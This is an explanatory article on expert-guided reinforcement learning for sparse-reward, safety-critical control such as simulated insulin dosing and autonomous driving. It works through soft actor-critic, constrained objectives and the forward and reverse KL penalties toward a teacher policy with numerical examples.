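# Expert-guided reinforcement learning for sparse-reward, safety-critical control, and the KL penalty toward a teacher policy

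## Why do reinforcement learners need a teacher when rewards are rare and mistakes are costly?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens next, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Expert-guided reinforcement learning adds a teacher, which may be a set of recorded examples, a human expert, a conventional controller or a large pretrained model that suggests actions. A teacher helps most when the reward is sparse and the system is also safety-critical. The learner then almost never earns a reward by luck, and a bad action can injure someone or wreck a machine.

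### States, actions and returns

For example, Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, simulated insulin dosing for a diabetic patient after a meal, in ten-minute steps. At each step the controller receives the state, which consists of the patient's blood glucose, its change since the last reading and the time since the meal. The controller then sets the insulin dose, which is the action. The patient's body moves to a new state, and the controller receives a reward.

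The reward in this simulation comes from a medical risk formula. It is zero near 139 mg/dL, about −0.75 at 208 and about −2.2 at 70, so a reading 69 mg/dL too low is penalized roughly three times as heavily as one 69 mg/dL too high. Any reading outside the range from 10 to 1,000 mg/dL receives a reward of −100,000.

A policy, written π(a|s), is a rule that gives a probability for each action a in each state s. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

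r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward six hours (36 steps) away is multiplied by 0.99³⁶, which reduces it to about 70% of its original value.

Insulin acts slowly, so the reward at the next reading carries little information about whether a dose was wise. The learner therefore needs a critic, or Q-function, which estimates the return Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The critic is trained to satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of a dose equals the reward at this step plus γ times the value of the policy's next action. Repeated updates can pass the penalty for a dangerous low at midnight back, one step at a time, to the evening dose that caused it.

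### A reward that almost never comes

Tian and colleagues use a dense reward, which gives a graded score for every reading. Many tasks have no formula for such a score, or have one that a learner can exploit without doing what the designer wanted. The simple alternative is a sparse reward, which *FlashRFCL* (2026) defines as 1 if the next state is a success and 0 otherwise. For the insulin pump, this might mean a single point at midnight if the patient's glucose stayed in its target range all day.

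This reward reflects the goal accurately but is very hard to learn from. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, point out that all unsuccessful attempts have the same total reward. A day with ten minutes outside the target band scores zero, as does a day that ends in hospital. The learner cannot tell from these scores which day was better, so it has no direction in which to improve until it succeeds by chance. Even then, it must work out which of the day's 144 doses contributed to the success.

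Reinforcement learners can also handle sparse rewards without a teacher. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains robots on sparse rewards without demonstrations, by starting some attempts close to the goal and setting easier goals close to the start, then growing the two sets toward each other. But this requires placing the system in whatever state the curriculum calls for, which is possible in a simulator but not with a patient.

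### Failures during training

An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and random doses of insulin are dangerous. In simulations by Tian and colleagues, an episode ended and counted as a failure once the state crossed a safety bound. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm explained below, failed in an average of 19.0 of its first 100 glucose episodes, though this varied widely between runs. It failed in 59.4 of 100 in a harder version with two hormones, and in 99.2 of 100 in a chemical reactor, where crossing a bound can mean an explosion. A model predictive controller had no failures. It uses an approximate model of the system to plan several steps ahead, and replans at every step.

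The glucose task had a dense reward, so sparsity did not cause the failures there. Sparse rewards lead to more failures by prolonging the search. If SAC kept failing at the rate it did on the glucose task, every further hundred episodes before its first success would add about nineteen failures.

How much failure is acceptable during training depends on the system. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) taught a small four-legged robot to walk in about 400 episodes over two hours, entirely on the real machine, but warned that too many falls would eventually damage it. Such trial and error is not acceptable in medicine. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, a 2025 paper on insulin control, reports tests only on virtual patients because insulin dosing is dangerous. Most learners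 rightly make their mistakes in simulation. But in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected that simulators would be too crude for some problems, especially those involving people, and that training would then have to move into the real world.

A training failure is a safety violation that happens while the system is still learning, and a test failure is one that the finished policy commits. A method can have many training failures and still produce a policy with few or no test failures. SAC eventually converged to working policies in the tasks above, but its safety violations during training would have been unacceptable in a clinic.

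The usual formal treatment of safety is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost c(s, a), separate from the reward, which might be 1 whenever glucose falls dangerously low and 0 otherwise. Write J_r(π) for the expected discounted sum of rewards under a policy and J_c(π) for the expected discounted sum of costs. The problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where a human picks the limit d. Why not just subtract a penalty from the reward? Ray and colleagues give two reasons. Nobody can tell in advance which size of penalty will produce the desired level of safety: too small and the learner behaves dangerously, too large and it may learn nothing at all. And a penalty that yields a safe policy in the end does nothing to guarantee safety along the way. Many algorithms therefore maximise J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) and adjust the multiplier λ as they go, so that the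 price of danger rises while the policy is over its limit.

That addresses the first reason better than the second. The limit applies to the final policy, but harm accumulates over every policy tried during training. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the total of J_c over all those policies the main quantity to minimise in safe exploration. Ray and colleagues recommend a similar measure, the average cost over all of training, alongside the final policy's reward and cost.

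A limit on average cost can also allow serious harm. Suppose each severe low has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01 per day. Ignoring discounting, a policy can harm one patient in a hundred each day and still satisfy the constraint. The average also doesn't show how long each unsafe period lasts. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) compare two paths with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three. For a patient with a reading every ten minutes, eight in a row means over an hour of low blood sugar. Eckel et al. propose tracking the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as well as the total.

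Adding a safety constraint doesn't give the learner information about which actions will violate it. Tian and colleagues also tested constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm designed for problems with constraints. It failed in 8.0% of its first 100 episodes on the glucose task, 72.4% on the two-hormone version and 100% on the reactor. An algorithm with no model of the system learns which actions are harmful by taking them. Practice in an approximate simulator reduced failures in the real task but mostly did not eliminate them. The learner needs this knowledge before it takes its first harmful action, which is the strongest reason for having a teacher.

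### How soft actor-critic works

Most of the methods in this field build on SAC, which remains in active use. *FlashSAC* (2026), a fast variant, clearly outperforms proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice for training robots in simulation, on tasks such as humanoid walking and handling objects with a robot hand. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) uses another variant to train policies that then run on real humanoid robots. Both train in massively parallel simulation, where falls do no damage, so their success is evidence of SAC's speed but not of its safety.

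SAC maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. It measures randomness by the policy's entropy H, the average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions, which is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. At each step the learner receives r + αH, where r is the reward and the temperature α sets the weight of the entropy. The bonus keeps the policy from settling on one behaviour too early.

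The algorithm alternates between acting and learning. When it acts, it samples a dose from the current policy, observes the result and stores the transition in a replay buffer. Each transition consists of the state s, the action a, the reward r, the next state s′ and a flag f that equals 1 if the episode ended. When it learns, it draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer and slightly updates each of its neural networks.

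The critics come first. For every transition in the batch, SAC samples a fresh action a′ from the current policy in the next state and computes a target:

y = r + γ(1 − f) × (min(Q̄₁(s′, a′), Q̄₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′))

Training then moves each critic's estimate Q(s, a) closer to y by reducing the squared difference between them. Suppose the reward is −0.75, the two critics' estimates for the next dose are −12 and −10, α is 0.2, log π(a′|s′) is −0.7 and γ is 0.99. The lower estimate is −12 and the entropy term adds 0.14, so the target y is −0.75 + 0.99 × (−11.86), or about −12.5.

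Training two critics and using the lower of their estimates counteracts overestimation. Critics make errors in both directions, but the policy favors actions with high estimates, so the errors that matter are mostly overestimates. In a safety-critical system that sets doses, an overestimate can make a dangerous dose look like a good one. Haarnoja and colleagues could train even a difficult simulated humanoid with one critic, but using two made learning significantly faster.

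The bars over Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ mark target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the critics. Without them, each critic's training target would move whenever the critic changed. After every update, the copy's parameters θ̄ shift slightly toward the critic's current parameters θ, following θ̄ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ̄ with a small τ. If τ is 0.005, the copy closes 0.5% of the gap each time.

Then the policy, or actor, takes a step to reduce the loss

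α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a)),

averaged over states from the buffer and actions from the policy. The second term pulls probability toward doses that the critics rate highly, and the first resists concentrating it all on one dose. SAC produces each action by passing random noise through the policy network, so it can calculate how a small change in the network would change the dose, and how that change in dose would alter the critics' score. A last step tunes α automatically, raising it when the policy's entropy drops below a chosen target and lowering it when the entropy is above.

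In these equations, if every r in the buffer is zero, only entropy contributes to the target. Leaving aside episodes that end early, the best policy under such targets is uniformly random. Until the first success, SAC therefore trains the policy to act randomly in a system where random actions do harm.

### Why the learner can use someone else's experience

A stored transition does not record who chose the action a. To compute the target y, the learner needs the reward and next state that followed from a, plus an action a′ that it can sample from its current policy. The calculation is the same whether a came from an earlier version of the learner's policy, a doctor or a conventional controller. This is off-policy learning, and Haarnoja and colleagues state that SAC can train both its critics and its policy entirely on such data. PPO is on-policy, so it needs new samples from the current policy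 for nearly every update and cannot directly use a record of doses that someone else chose.

A few successful days in the buffer can give the critics a non-zero reward to learn from before the learner has ever succeeded. But the data correct the critics only for actions that somebody took. If no doctor ever gave ten units at bedtime, the critics' estimate of that dose's value is a guess, and the actor may act on it.

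### KL divergence, and SAC's hidden teacher

To keep a learner close to a teacher, one needs a measure of how far apart two policies are. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a learner π and a reference policy π₀ in a given state,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)),

summed over actions. It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise.

Suppose a learner can either withhold insulin or give a dose. It withholds with probability 0.9 and doses with probability 0.1, while the reference policy assigns each action a probability of 0.5. The KL divergence of the learner's policy from the reference is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. Swapping the two policies gives 0.511, so the order matters.

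The direction of the KL divergence can matter a great deal. If the teacher π₀ withholds a dose with probability 0.99 and gives it with probability 0.01, while the learner π does each with probability 0.5, then KL(π‖π₀) is 1.61 and KL(π₀‖π) is 0.64. As the teacher's probability of dosing approaches zero, KL(π‖π₀) grows without limit, while KL(π₀‖π) never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. A KL(π‖π₀) penalty therefore heavily penalizes a learner for actions the teacher almost never takes.

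SAC already contains a penalty of this kind. Set π₀ to the uniform policy u over n actions, each with probability 1/n. Then

KL(π‖u) = Σ π(a) ln π(a) + ln n = ln n − H(π).

In the example the learner's entropy is 0.325, and ln 2 − 0.325 gives the same 0.368 as before. Rewarding entropy is therefore equivalent to penalising KL divergence from the uniform policy, up to the constant ln n. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) makes the same observation. Because ordinary SAC rewards entropy, it in effect has a teacher that picks actions at random.

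The constant is harmless only if the policy cannot change how long an episode lasts. Otherwise, each extra step adds another α ln n under the entropy version but not under the KL version, so the two may rank policies differently. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, found such failures in episodic tasks, where the entropy reward obscured the task reward. In their experiments, leaving entropy out of the critics' targets but keeping it in the actor's loss worked as well or better.

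KL divergence has a different role in SAC, where the actor's update in effect minimises the divergence from the policy to a distribution that weights each action by exp(Q/α). In *Bidirectional Soft Actor-Critic*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied this update with the two distributions swapped. The swapped version has an exact solution for bell-shaped policies but isn't guaranteed to improve the expected value.

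### Kinds of teacher, and where their help enters

The easiest teacher to consult is a set of recorded demonstrations. The method in *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) needs only a few successful demonstrations, which need not be optimal. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to turn them into a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. Rudner and colleagues note that cloning is rarely enough by itself in complex tasks, since demonstrations are expensive and usually few. Recordings also give no guidance in situations the expert never encountered.

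An expert whom the learner can query, such as a doctor watching the pump, can respond to whatever state the learner has reached, but this takes the expert's time. Model-based controllers like the one in Tian and colleagues' tests can supply an action at every step, however long training runs, and can have safety limits built in, but they are only as good as their model of the patient. Foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data, are the newest kind of teacher. Some evaluate images of a scene. Others, called vision-language-action models, turn a camera picture and a written instruction directly into robot movements.

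Whichever teacher is available, its help can enter learning through the data, the reward, the executed action or the loss.

The simplest way for a teacher to help is through the data, with its transitions added to the replay buffer for SAC to train on. This changes nothing else in the algorithm, but it does not directly block the next dose the learner chooses.

A teacher can instead add to the reward, so that the learner is rewarded for progress before it succeeds. Careless additions can change which policy is best, but potential-based shaping avoids this. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is a score for how promising a state looks. When the discounted additions are summed over an episode, the intermediate Φ terms cancel. If Φ is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the learner's actions, so the best policy doesn't change. Müller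 and Kudenko learn Φ from a small vision-language model that compares pairs of images and picks the one nearer the goal. Wrong picks slow learning but don't change the best policy.

A teacher can help by changing the action that reaches the system. Tian and colleagues blend the teacher's and learner's proposals into one dose, βa_teacher + (1 − β)a_learner, with β close to 1 at the start. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) tracks total cost and hands control to a safe prior policy when the budget is at risk. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) argues for using a teacher's guidance mainly early in training, then removing it. Only this approach lets the teacher change a dose before the patient receives it, which makes it the natural place to prevent training failures. It depends on off-policy learning, because the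 dose in the buffer is no longer the one the learner proposed.

Finally, the teacher can enter through the loss. Rudner and colleagues study the most common version, which replaces SAC's uniform policy with a teacher policy π₀, so that each step earns

r − α KL(π‖π₀).

The temperature α now sets how strongly the objective keeps the learner close to the teacher, and the best policy under this objective has a closed form that reweights the teacher's probabilities. The teacher must therefore assign probabilities to actions, which makes it an action prior. If the teacher is a controller that returns a single dose, we must first put a distribution around that dose, and the width of the distribution matters a great deal.

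## How does a KL penalty pull a policy toward its teacher?

A learner that earns r − α KL(π‖π₀) at each step pays whenever its probabilities differ from the teacher's. It looks for the policy that maximises the discounted sum of what remains:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ − α KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π₀(·|sₜ)) ) ],

where E is the average over the episodes that π produces. An exact copy of the teacher pays no penalty and collects the teacher's return. Any other policy has to earn enough extra reward to cover the cost of disagreeing.

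Disagreements in later states cost something too, so the critic has to count them. The soft Bellman equations do this with two linked quantities:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − α KL(π(·|s)‖π₀(·|s))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V is the value of a state before the learner picks an action, and it includes the penalty in that state. Q is the value after the learner picks an action, so it includes penalties only from the next state onward.

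SAC's code needs a small change. In the critics' target, −α log π(a′|s′) becomes −α(log π(a′|s′) − log π₀(a′|s′)). The earlier insulin update had a reward of −0.75, a lower critic estimate of −12, α = 0.2 and log π(a′|s′) = −0.7. If the teacher gives the next dose a low probability, with log π₀ = −3, the new term subtracts 0.46 and the target falls from about −12.5 to about −13.1. If the teacher gives the dose a higher probability than the learner does, the term adds a little to the target, but the penalty averaged over the learner's own actions is never negative.

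### The best policy reweights the teacher

In a single state, with Q held fixed, the problem is to

maximise Σ π(a)Q(a) − α Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), subject to Σ π(a) = 1.

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Matching*, a paper about training language models to reason, give the full derivation. Attach a multiplier λ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

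Q(a) − α(ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(a) gives π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/α) times a factor that is the same for every action. That factor only scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The optimum is therefore

π\*(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α).

Substituting π\* into the objective gives the value of the state, V(s) = α ln Z(s). Do and colleagues prove that each application of the Bellman equation with this V shrinks any error to at most γ times its previous size, so the equation has exactly one solution.

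*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) gives a shorter proof. For any policy π, the objective equals α ln Z − α KL(π‖π\*). Since KL is zero only when two distributions agree, π\* is the unique best policy. A policy whose divergence from π\* is 0.1 scores 0.1α below the optimum in that state.

Why does π\* score at least as well as the teacher? The teacher pays no penalty, so its score is simply Σ π₀(a)Q(a). π\* has the highest score of any policy even after paying, so

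Σ π\*(a)Q(a) ≥ Σ π₀(a)Q(a) + α KL(π\*‖π₀).

*XQCfD* (2026), a fast actor-critic method that uses a cloned policy as π₀, relies on an inequality of this kind for its improvement guarantee. But both sides of the inequality use the same critic. If the critic overestimates the value of a dangerous dose, reweighting moves probability toward that dose and the inequality still holds. The policy is guaranteed to improve only according to the critic's estimates, so a patient benefits only as far as those estimates are right.

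When rewards are sparse, a KL-regularised learner imitates its teacher until its first success, whereas ordinary SAC acts at random until then. While every reward is zero and the critic assigns all actions the same value, the exponential in the formula is the same for every action, so π\* equals π₀.

The optimal policy under the penalty never takes an action that the teacher never takes, because it multiplies the teacher's probability for each action by an exponential, and zero times any exponential is zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that if π₀ gives every action some probability, so does the optimum. A dangerous dose that the teacher gives one time in a thousand may therefore become rarer, but its probability never reaches zero.

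### How much better must an action be?

Suppose the teacher takes action A 98% of the time and action B 2% of the time, and the critic rates B higher by 1. Dividing the formula for B by the formula for A removes Z:

π\*(B)/π\*(A) = (0.02/0.98) × exp(1/α).

At α = 1 the exponential is 2.7, and the learner picks B about 5% of the time. At α = 0.25 the exponential is 55, and the learner picks B 53% of the time. At α = 0.1 the exponential is about 22,000, and the learner picks B 99.8% of the time.

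The two actions are equally likely when the exponential exactly cancels the teacher's odds. This gives a break-even temperature:

α = (Q(B) − Q(A)) / ln(π₀(A)/π₀(B)).

The break-even temperature here is 1/ln 49, or about 0.26. The learner mostly follows the teacher above that temperature and the critic below it. Because of the logarithm, the break-even temperature changes slowly with the teacher's confidence. If the teacher took B a hundred times less often, at 0.02%, it would only fall to 0.12.

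Sparse rewards shrink the value gap. If B raises the chance of earning the insulin learner's single point at midnight, 144 steps away, by ten percentage points, then with γ = 0.99 it is worth only 0.1 × 0.99¹⁴⁴, or about 0.024, more than A. The break-even temperature drops to 0.006. A temperature of 0.1 would therefore hold the learner almost completely to the teacher, even though it is small compared with a reward of 1, so α needs to be chosen carefully.

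With continuous actions, the width of the teacher's distribution takes the place of the odds. If the teacher's doses follow a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the critic's estimate rises by g for each extra unit of insulin, the reweighted policy is the same distribution with its mean shifted by σ₀²g/α. With g = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the mean shifts by 0.5 units when the teacher's standard deviation is 0.5 units. For a teacher with the same mean dose but a standard deviation of 0.1 units, it shifts by only 0.02 units. As σ₀ approaches zero, so does the shift, and Rudner and colleagues showed that the actor's gradients can explode.

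This all assumes a fixed teacher. Some algorithms instead use the learner's own previous policy as the reference, including maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), which *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) describes alongside SAC. If Q doesn't change, each update multiplies the previous policy by exp(Q/α), so after k updates the policy is proportional to π₀ exp(kQ/α). In the example with α = 1, B's share is 5% after one update, 53% after four and 99.8% after ten. A moving reference therefore slows learning without changing the final policy, while a fixed teacher changes the final policy as long as α is above zero.

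### Keeping the entropy bonus as well

Some methods add a teacher penalty to SAC and leave its entropy bonus on. With weight α on the entropy and weight β on the penalty, the objective in one state is

Σ π(a)Q(a) + αH(π) − β KL(π‖π₀).

The negative KL divergence is itself an entropy plus a term for the teacher: −KL(π‖π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(a) ln π₀(a). Substituting this gives

Σ π(a)(Q(a) + β ln π₀(a)) + (α + β)H(π),

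which is ordinary SAC with temperature α + β and a bonus of β ln π₀(a) for each action. Its optimum is

π\*(a) ∝ π₀(a)^(β/(α+β)) × exp(Q(a)/(α+β)).

Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017) derived this formula in *Distral*. The exponent on π₀ is below 1, so it flattens the teacher's preferences. If the weights are equal, the exponent is one half and the teacher's odds of 49 to 1 become 7 to 1. If the critic assigns A and B the same value, the learner then takes B 12.5% of the time, compared with the teacher's 2%. If B is a dose that the teacher avoids for good reason, the entropy bonus makes it about six times as common without any evidence in its favour.

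The entropy bonus doesn't always help B, because dividing Q by α + β also weakens the critic's influence. The bonus pulls the policy toward an even split, so it makes B less likely if the penalty alone would put B above 50%. When B is worth 1 more and both weights are 0.25, the learner takes B 51% of the time, slightly less than the 53% it reaches with the penalty alone.

Teh and colleagues kept both terms because they trained policies for several tasks at once, and their π₀ was a shared policy that learned from all of them. Without the entropy bonus, the shared policy and the task policies could all converge on the solution to an easy task and stop exploring the harder ones. A fixed expert doesn't change with the learner, so the argument for a second bonus is weaker, particularly when extra randomness is dangerous.

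In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the KL penalty uses the previous policy as its reference, and the critic Q already subtracts a penalty for safety costs from the reward. Combining the entropy and KL terms gives a new policy proportional to π_old^(1−ω) exp(ωQ/α), where ω, between 0 and 1, sets the step size. The same formula can therefore describe either limiting how far a policy moves in one update or keeping it close to a teacher, depending on which policy is the reference.

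### In the actor alone, or in the critics too?

The objective J(π) counts the penalty at every future step, so strictly the penalty belongs in the critics' targets as well as the actor's loss. Many implementations put it only in the actor's loss. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) calls the first design a value penalty and the second policy regularisation.

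Suppose one road leads to a junction where the learner will have to depart from the teacher's policy. With a value penalty, the critic gives the turn onto that road a lower Q-value because the estimate includes the later penalty. With the penalty in the actor alone, the Q-value excludes that later penalty, and the learner takes the road if the expected reward is higher. The second design doesn't optimise J(π) exactly, but its Q-values remain estimates of actual reward, which makes them easier to interpret and keeps them on a sensible scale.

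Wu and colleagues compared the designs offline, where the learner has only a fixed dataset. They used four simulated walking and running robots, with five datasets of a million transitions per robot. The two designs performed similarly, with the value penalty slightly ahead. But *FOCAL* (2020), which introduced another offline method, reports that on harder tasks, such as a four-legged robot called Ant, the value penalty usually needed an extremely large weight to converge, which produced huge negative Q-values and exploding gradients in the critic.

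*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a method with both penalties by removing one at a time. On simulated robot-hand tasks such as handling a pen and opening a door, removing the actor's penalty reduced the average score to about zero. Removing the critics' penalty changed the averages by between −4.2% and +2.8%. The method penalises squared distance from recorded actions rather than KL, but the result suggests that the actor's penalty provides most of the benefit. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) uses only an actor penalty.

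Offline learners especially need the actor's penalty because, if the critic overrates an action that isn't in the data, they can't try the action and discover the error. An online learner can, so it may manage without the penalty, but in a safety-critical system each such discovery may be a failure during training.

### A driving study with a sparse reward

*Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2021) compared the two designs online. A simulated car had to turn left across heavy traffic without traffic lights, or get through a busy roundabout. Every tenth of a second, it received the three latest bird's-eye images of the road and chose a target speed and whether to change lanes. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

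To provide demonstrations for the teacher, a person drove the car with a keyboard. The researchers collected 40 successful drives in the roundabout and 40 for each of two left-turn styles, an aggressive style in which the driver nudged into traffic and a conservative style in which the driver waited for a gap. They then used behavioural cloning to train a policy on each set of drives. Each policy outputs a normal distribution over actions.

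Huang and colleagues wanted that bell curve to widen in unfamiliar situations, so that the penalty would leave more room to explore. They trained five networks on the same drives from different random starting points, and set the teacher's variance to the average of the five variances plus the variance of the five means. With just two networks that each have a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the combined standard deviation stays at 0.1 if both recommend the same speed, but rises to 0.32 if one recommends 0.2 and the other 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Huang and colleagues also added 0.1 to the teacher's final standard deviation to make sure it was wide enough.

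In the value-penalty version, α was 0.002 and the KL penalty replaced SAC's entropy bonus. The other version was a policy constraint. It left the critics alone and told the actor to maximise Q while keeping KL(π‖π₀) below 0.8, using a multiplier that rose whenever the divergence was over the limit. Each method had ten training runs of 100,000 steps. The policy with the best training return then drove through 50 new traffic flows, with these success rates:

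| Method | Left turn, aggressive teacher (%) | Left turn, conservative teacher (%) | Roundabout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning (the teacher itself) | 72 | 70 | 36 |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning | 26 | 24 | 32 |
| PPO | 64 | 64 | 34 |
| SAC | 78 | 78 | 74 |
| Policy constraint | 92 | 90 | 80 |
| Value penalty | 96 | 96 | 84 |

Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a policy to produce driving that a second network can't tell apart from the expert's.

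A learner can surpass its teacher even when it is penalized for every departure from the teacher's policy. In the roundabout, the cloned policy that served as teacher succeeded in 36% of drives, and the learner reached 84%. The guided learners also matched SAC's performance in fewer steps, using about 30% as many on the left turn and about 40% as many in the roundabout.

The value penalty and the policy constraint differ by only two or three drives out of 50, which could easily be chance. The value penalty also did better in the training curves for the roundabout. Huang and colleagues reasonably suggest that this is because a penalty at every step gives the critic something to learn from when the environment almost never gives a reward. On the left turn, the training curves were about equal.

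The comparison with SAC has a different weakness. The unguided methods did so badly with the sparse reward that the researchers gave them an extra bonus for speed. SAC then rushed across the intersection and had more collisions. The guided learner with a sparse reward beat unguided learners with a richer one, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of the speed bonus.

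Teacher quality mattered most in the roundabout, the harder task. Replacing the five networks with one reduced success there from 84% to 72%, and giving the teacher a fixed width reduced it to 66%. With 20 demonstrations instead of 40, the learner reached 78%, and with ten it reached 60%. Three of these results are below the 74% that SAC achieved without a teacher. On the aggressive left turn, the learner reached 92% even with ten demonstrations.

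A failure in this study could be a collision, leaving the road or running out of time, and the paper does not count collisions during training separately. The results are therefore evidence about learning speed and final skill more than about safety during training.

Later work has supported some of this early study's conclusions more than others. Rudner and colleagues found that single cloned networks become overconfident away from the demonstrations, which is consistent with the advantage of the five-network teacher. The value penalty has less support, because removing the critics' penalty changed little in the 2023 offline tests. Cloned teachers are still used. *XQCfD*, for example, starts the learner as a copy of the cloned policy and penalises departures from it.

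### The two directions of KL

The penalty so far has been the reverse KL, KL(π‖π₀). Swapping the policies gives the forward KL, KL(π₀‖π). *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, compares the two term by term.

In the forward KL, each action contributes π₀(a) ln(π₀(a)/π(a)). If the teacher sometimes takes an action and the learner's probability for it approaches zero, this term grows without limit, so the learner has to cover everything the teacher does. In the reverse KL, each action contributes π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), which is zero for any action the learner has dropped, so the learner can concentrate on part of the teacher's behaviour. If the teacher splits its choices evenly between two actions and the learner always takes one of them, the reverse KL is ln 2, about 0.69, while the forward KL is infinite.

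*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) points out that the direction of the KL divergence matters when the learner's policy is too simple to match the teacher's. At a certain junction, for example, a driver might stop half the time and cross at 8 metres per second the other half. A learner whose policy is a single bell curve can't represent both. The forward KL is lowest when the bell curve has the same mean and variance as the target, a result that Zhang and colleagues used in their version of SAC. Here the mean is 4 metres per second, so the learner enters the junction at a speed the driver never chose. The reverse KL favours a narrow curve around either stopping or crossing.

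If the learner can represent any policy, both penalties are lowest at an exact copy of the teacher. They still give different results once the critic pulls the learner away. With a forward penalty of weight β, setting the derivatives to zero gives

π\*(a) = βπ₀(a)/(λ − Q(a)),

where λ is the number above every Q(a) that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the two-action example, where B is worth 1 more and the teacher takes it 2% of the time, the learner picks B this often:

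| Weight of the penalty | Reverse KL(π‖π₀) | Forward KL(π₀‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 90% |

At high weights, the forward penalty lets the policy give more probability to an action the teacher rarely takes than the reverse penalty does. At low weights, it keeps more probability on the teacher's most likely action, because the penalty would be infinite if the policy never took that action.

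Most tests of the two directions use language models, and their results disagree. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results on mathematics with the reverse KL toward a reference model, probably because the forward KL kept the model's answers too random. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) used the previous policy as the reference and found that the forward KL gave steadier learning but a worse final model. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), however, the forward KL did significantly better. The reference there was a rough heuristic that the model wasn't meant to copy closely, so a penalty that only discouraged dropping plausible options worked well.

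*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) argues that reverse KL loses its usual tendency to concentrate the student's distribution when the student is too far from matching its teacher, and that the student can then end up more random than the teacher. Its experiments with large language models didn't show this on average. For a controller, these results suggest testing both forward and reverse KL, with particular attention to whether the teacher is an expert to follow or only a rough guide.

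The direction of the KL also matters at a separate stage, when an algorithm trains a network to approximate the best policy π\*. A SAC-style actor that follows the gradient of the penalised objective reduces KL(π‖π\*). MPO instead reduces KL(π\*‖π) by making actions more likely in proportion to exp(Q/α). An algorithm can therefore use a reverse penalty to define its target and a forward KL to fit the network to that target.

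### A teacher that gives only one answer

Many conventional controllers are deterministic, so they give every action but one a probability of zero. The reverse KL then contains the term π(a) ln(π(a)/0) for any other action that the learner might take. It has no finite value unless the learner copies the controller exactly, which makes the penalty useless for learning. Replacing the controller's single action with a bell curve centered on it would make the penalty finite.

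*ARAC* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used the forward KL instead. With a deterministic teacher, it reduces to −ln π(a₀), where a₀ is the teacher's action. This is finite as long as the learner gives a₀ some probability. It is also the usual behavioural cloning loss, applied here to states from the learner's own experience. In the two-action example, if the teacher always picks A but B is worth 1 more, a forward penalty of weight 0.25 leads the learner to pick A 25% of the time and B 75%.

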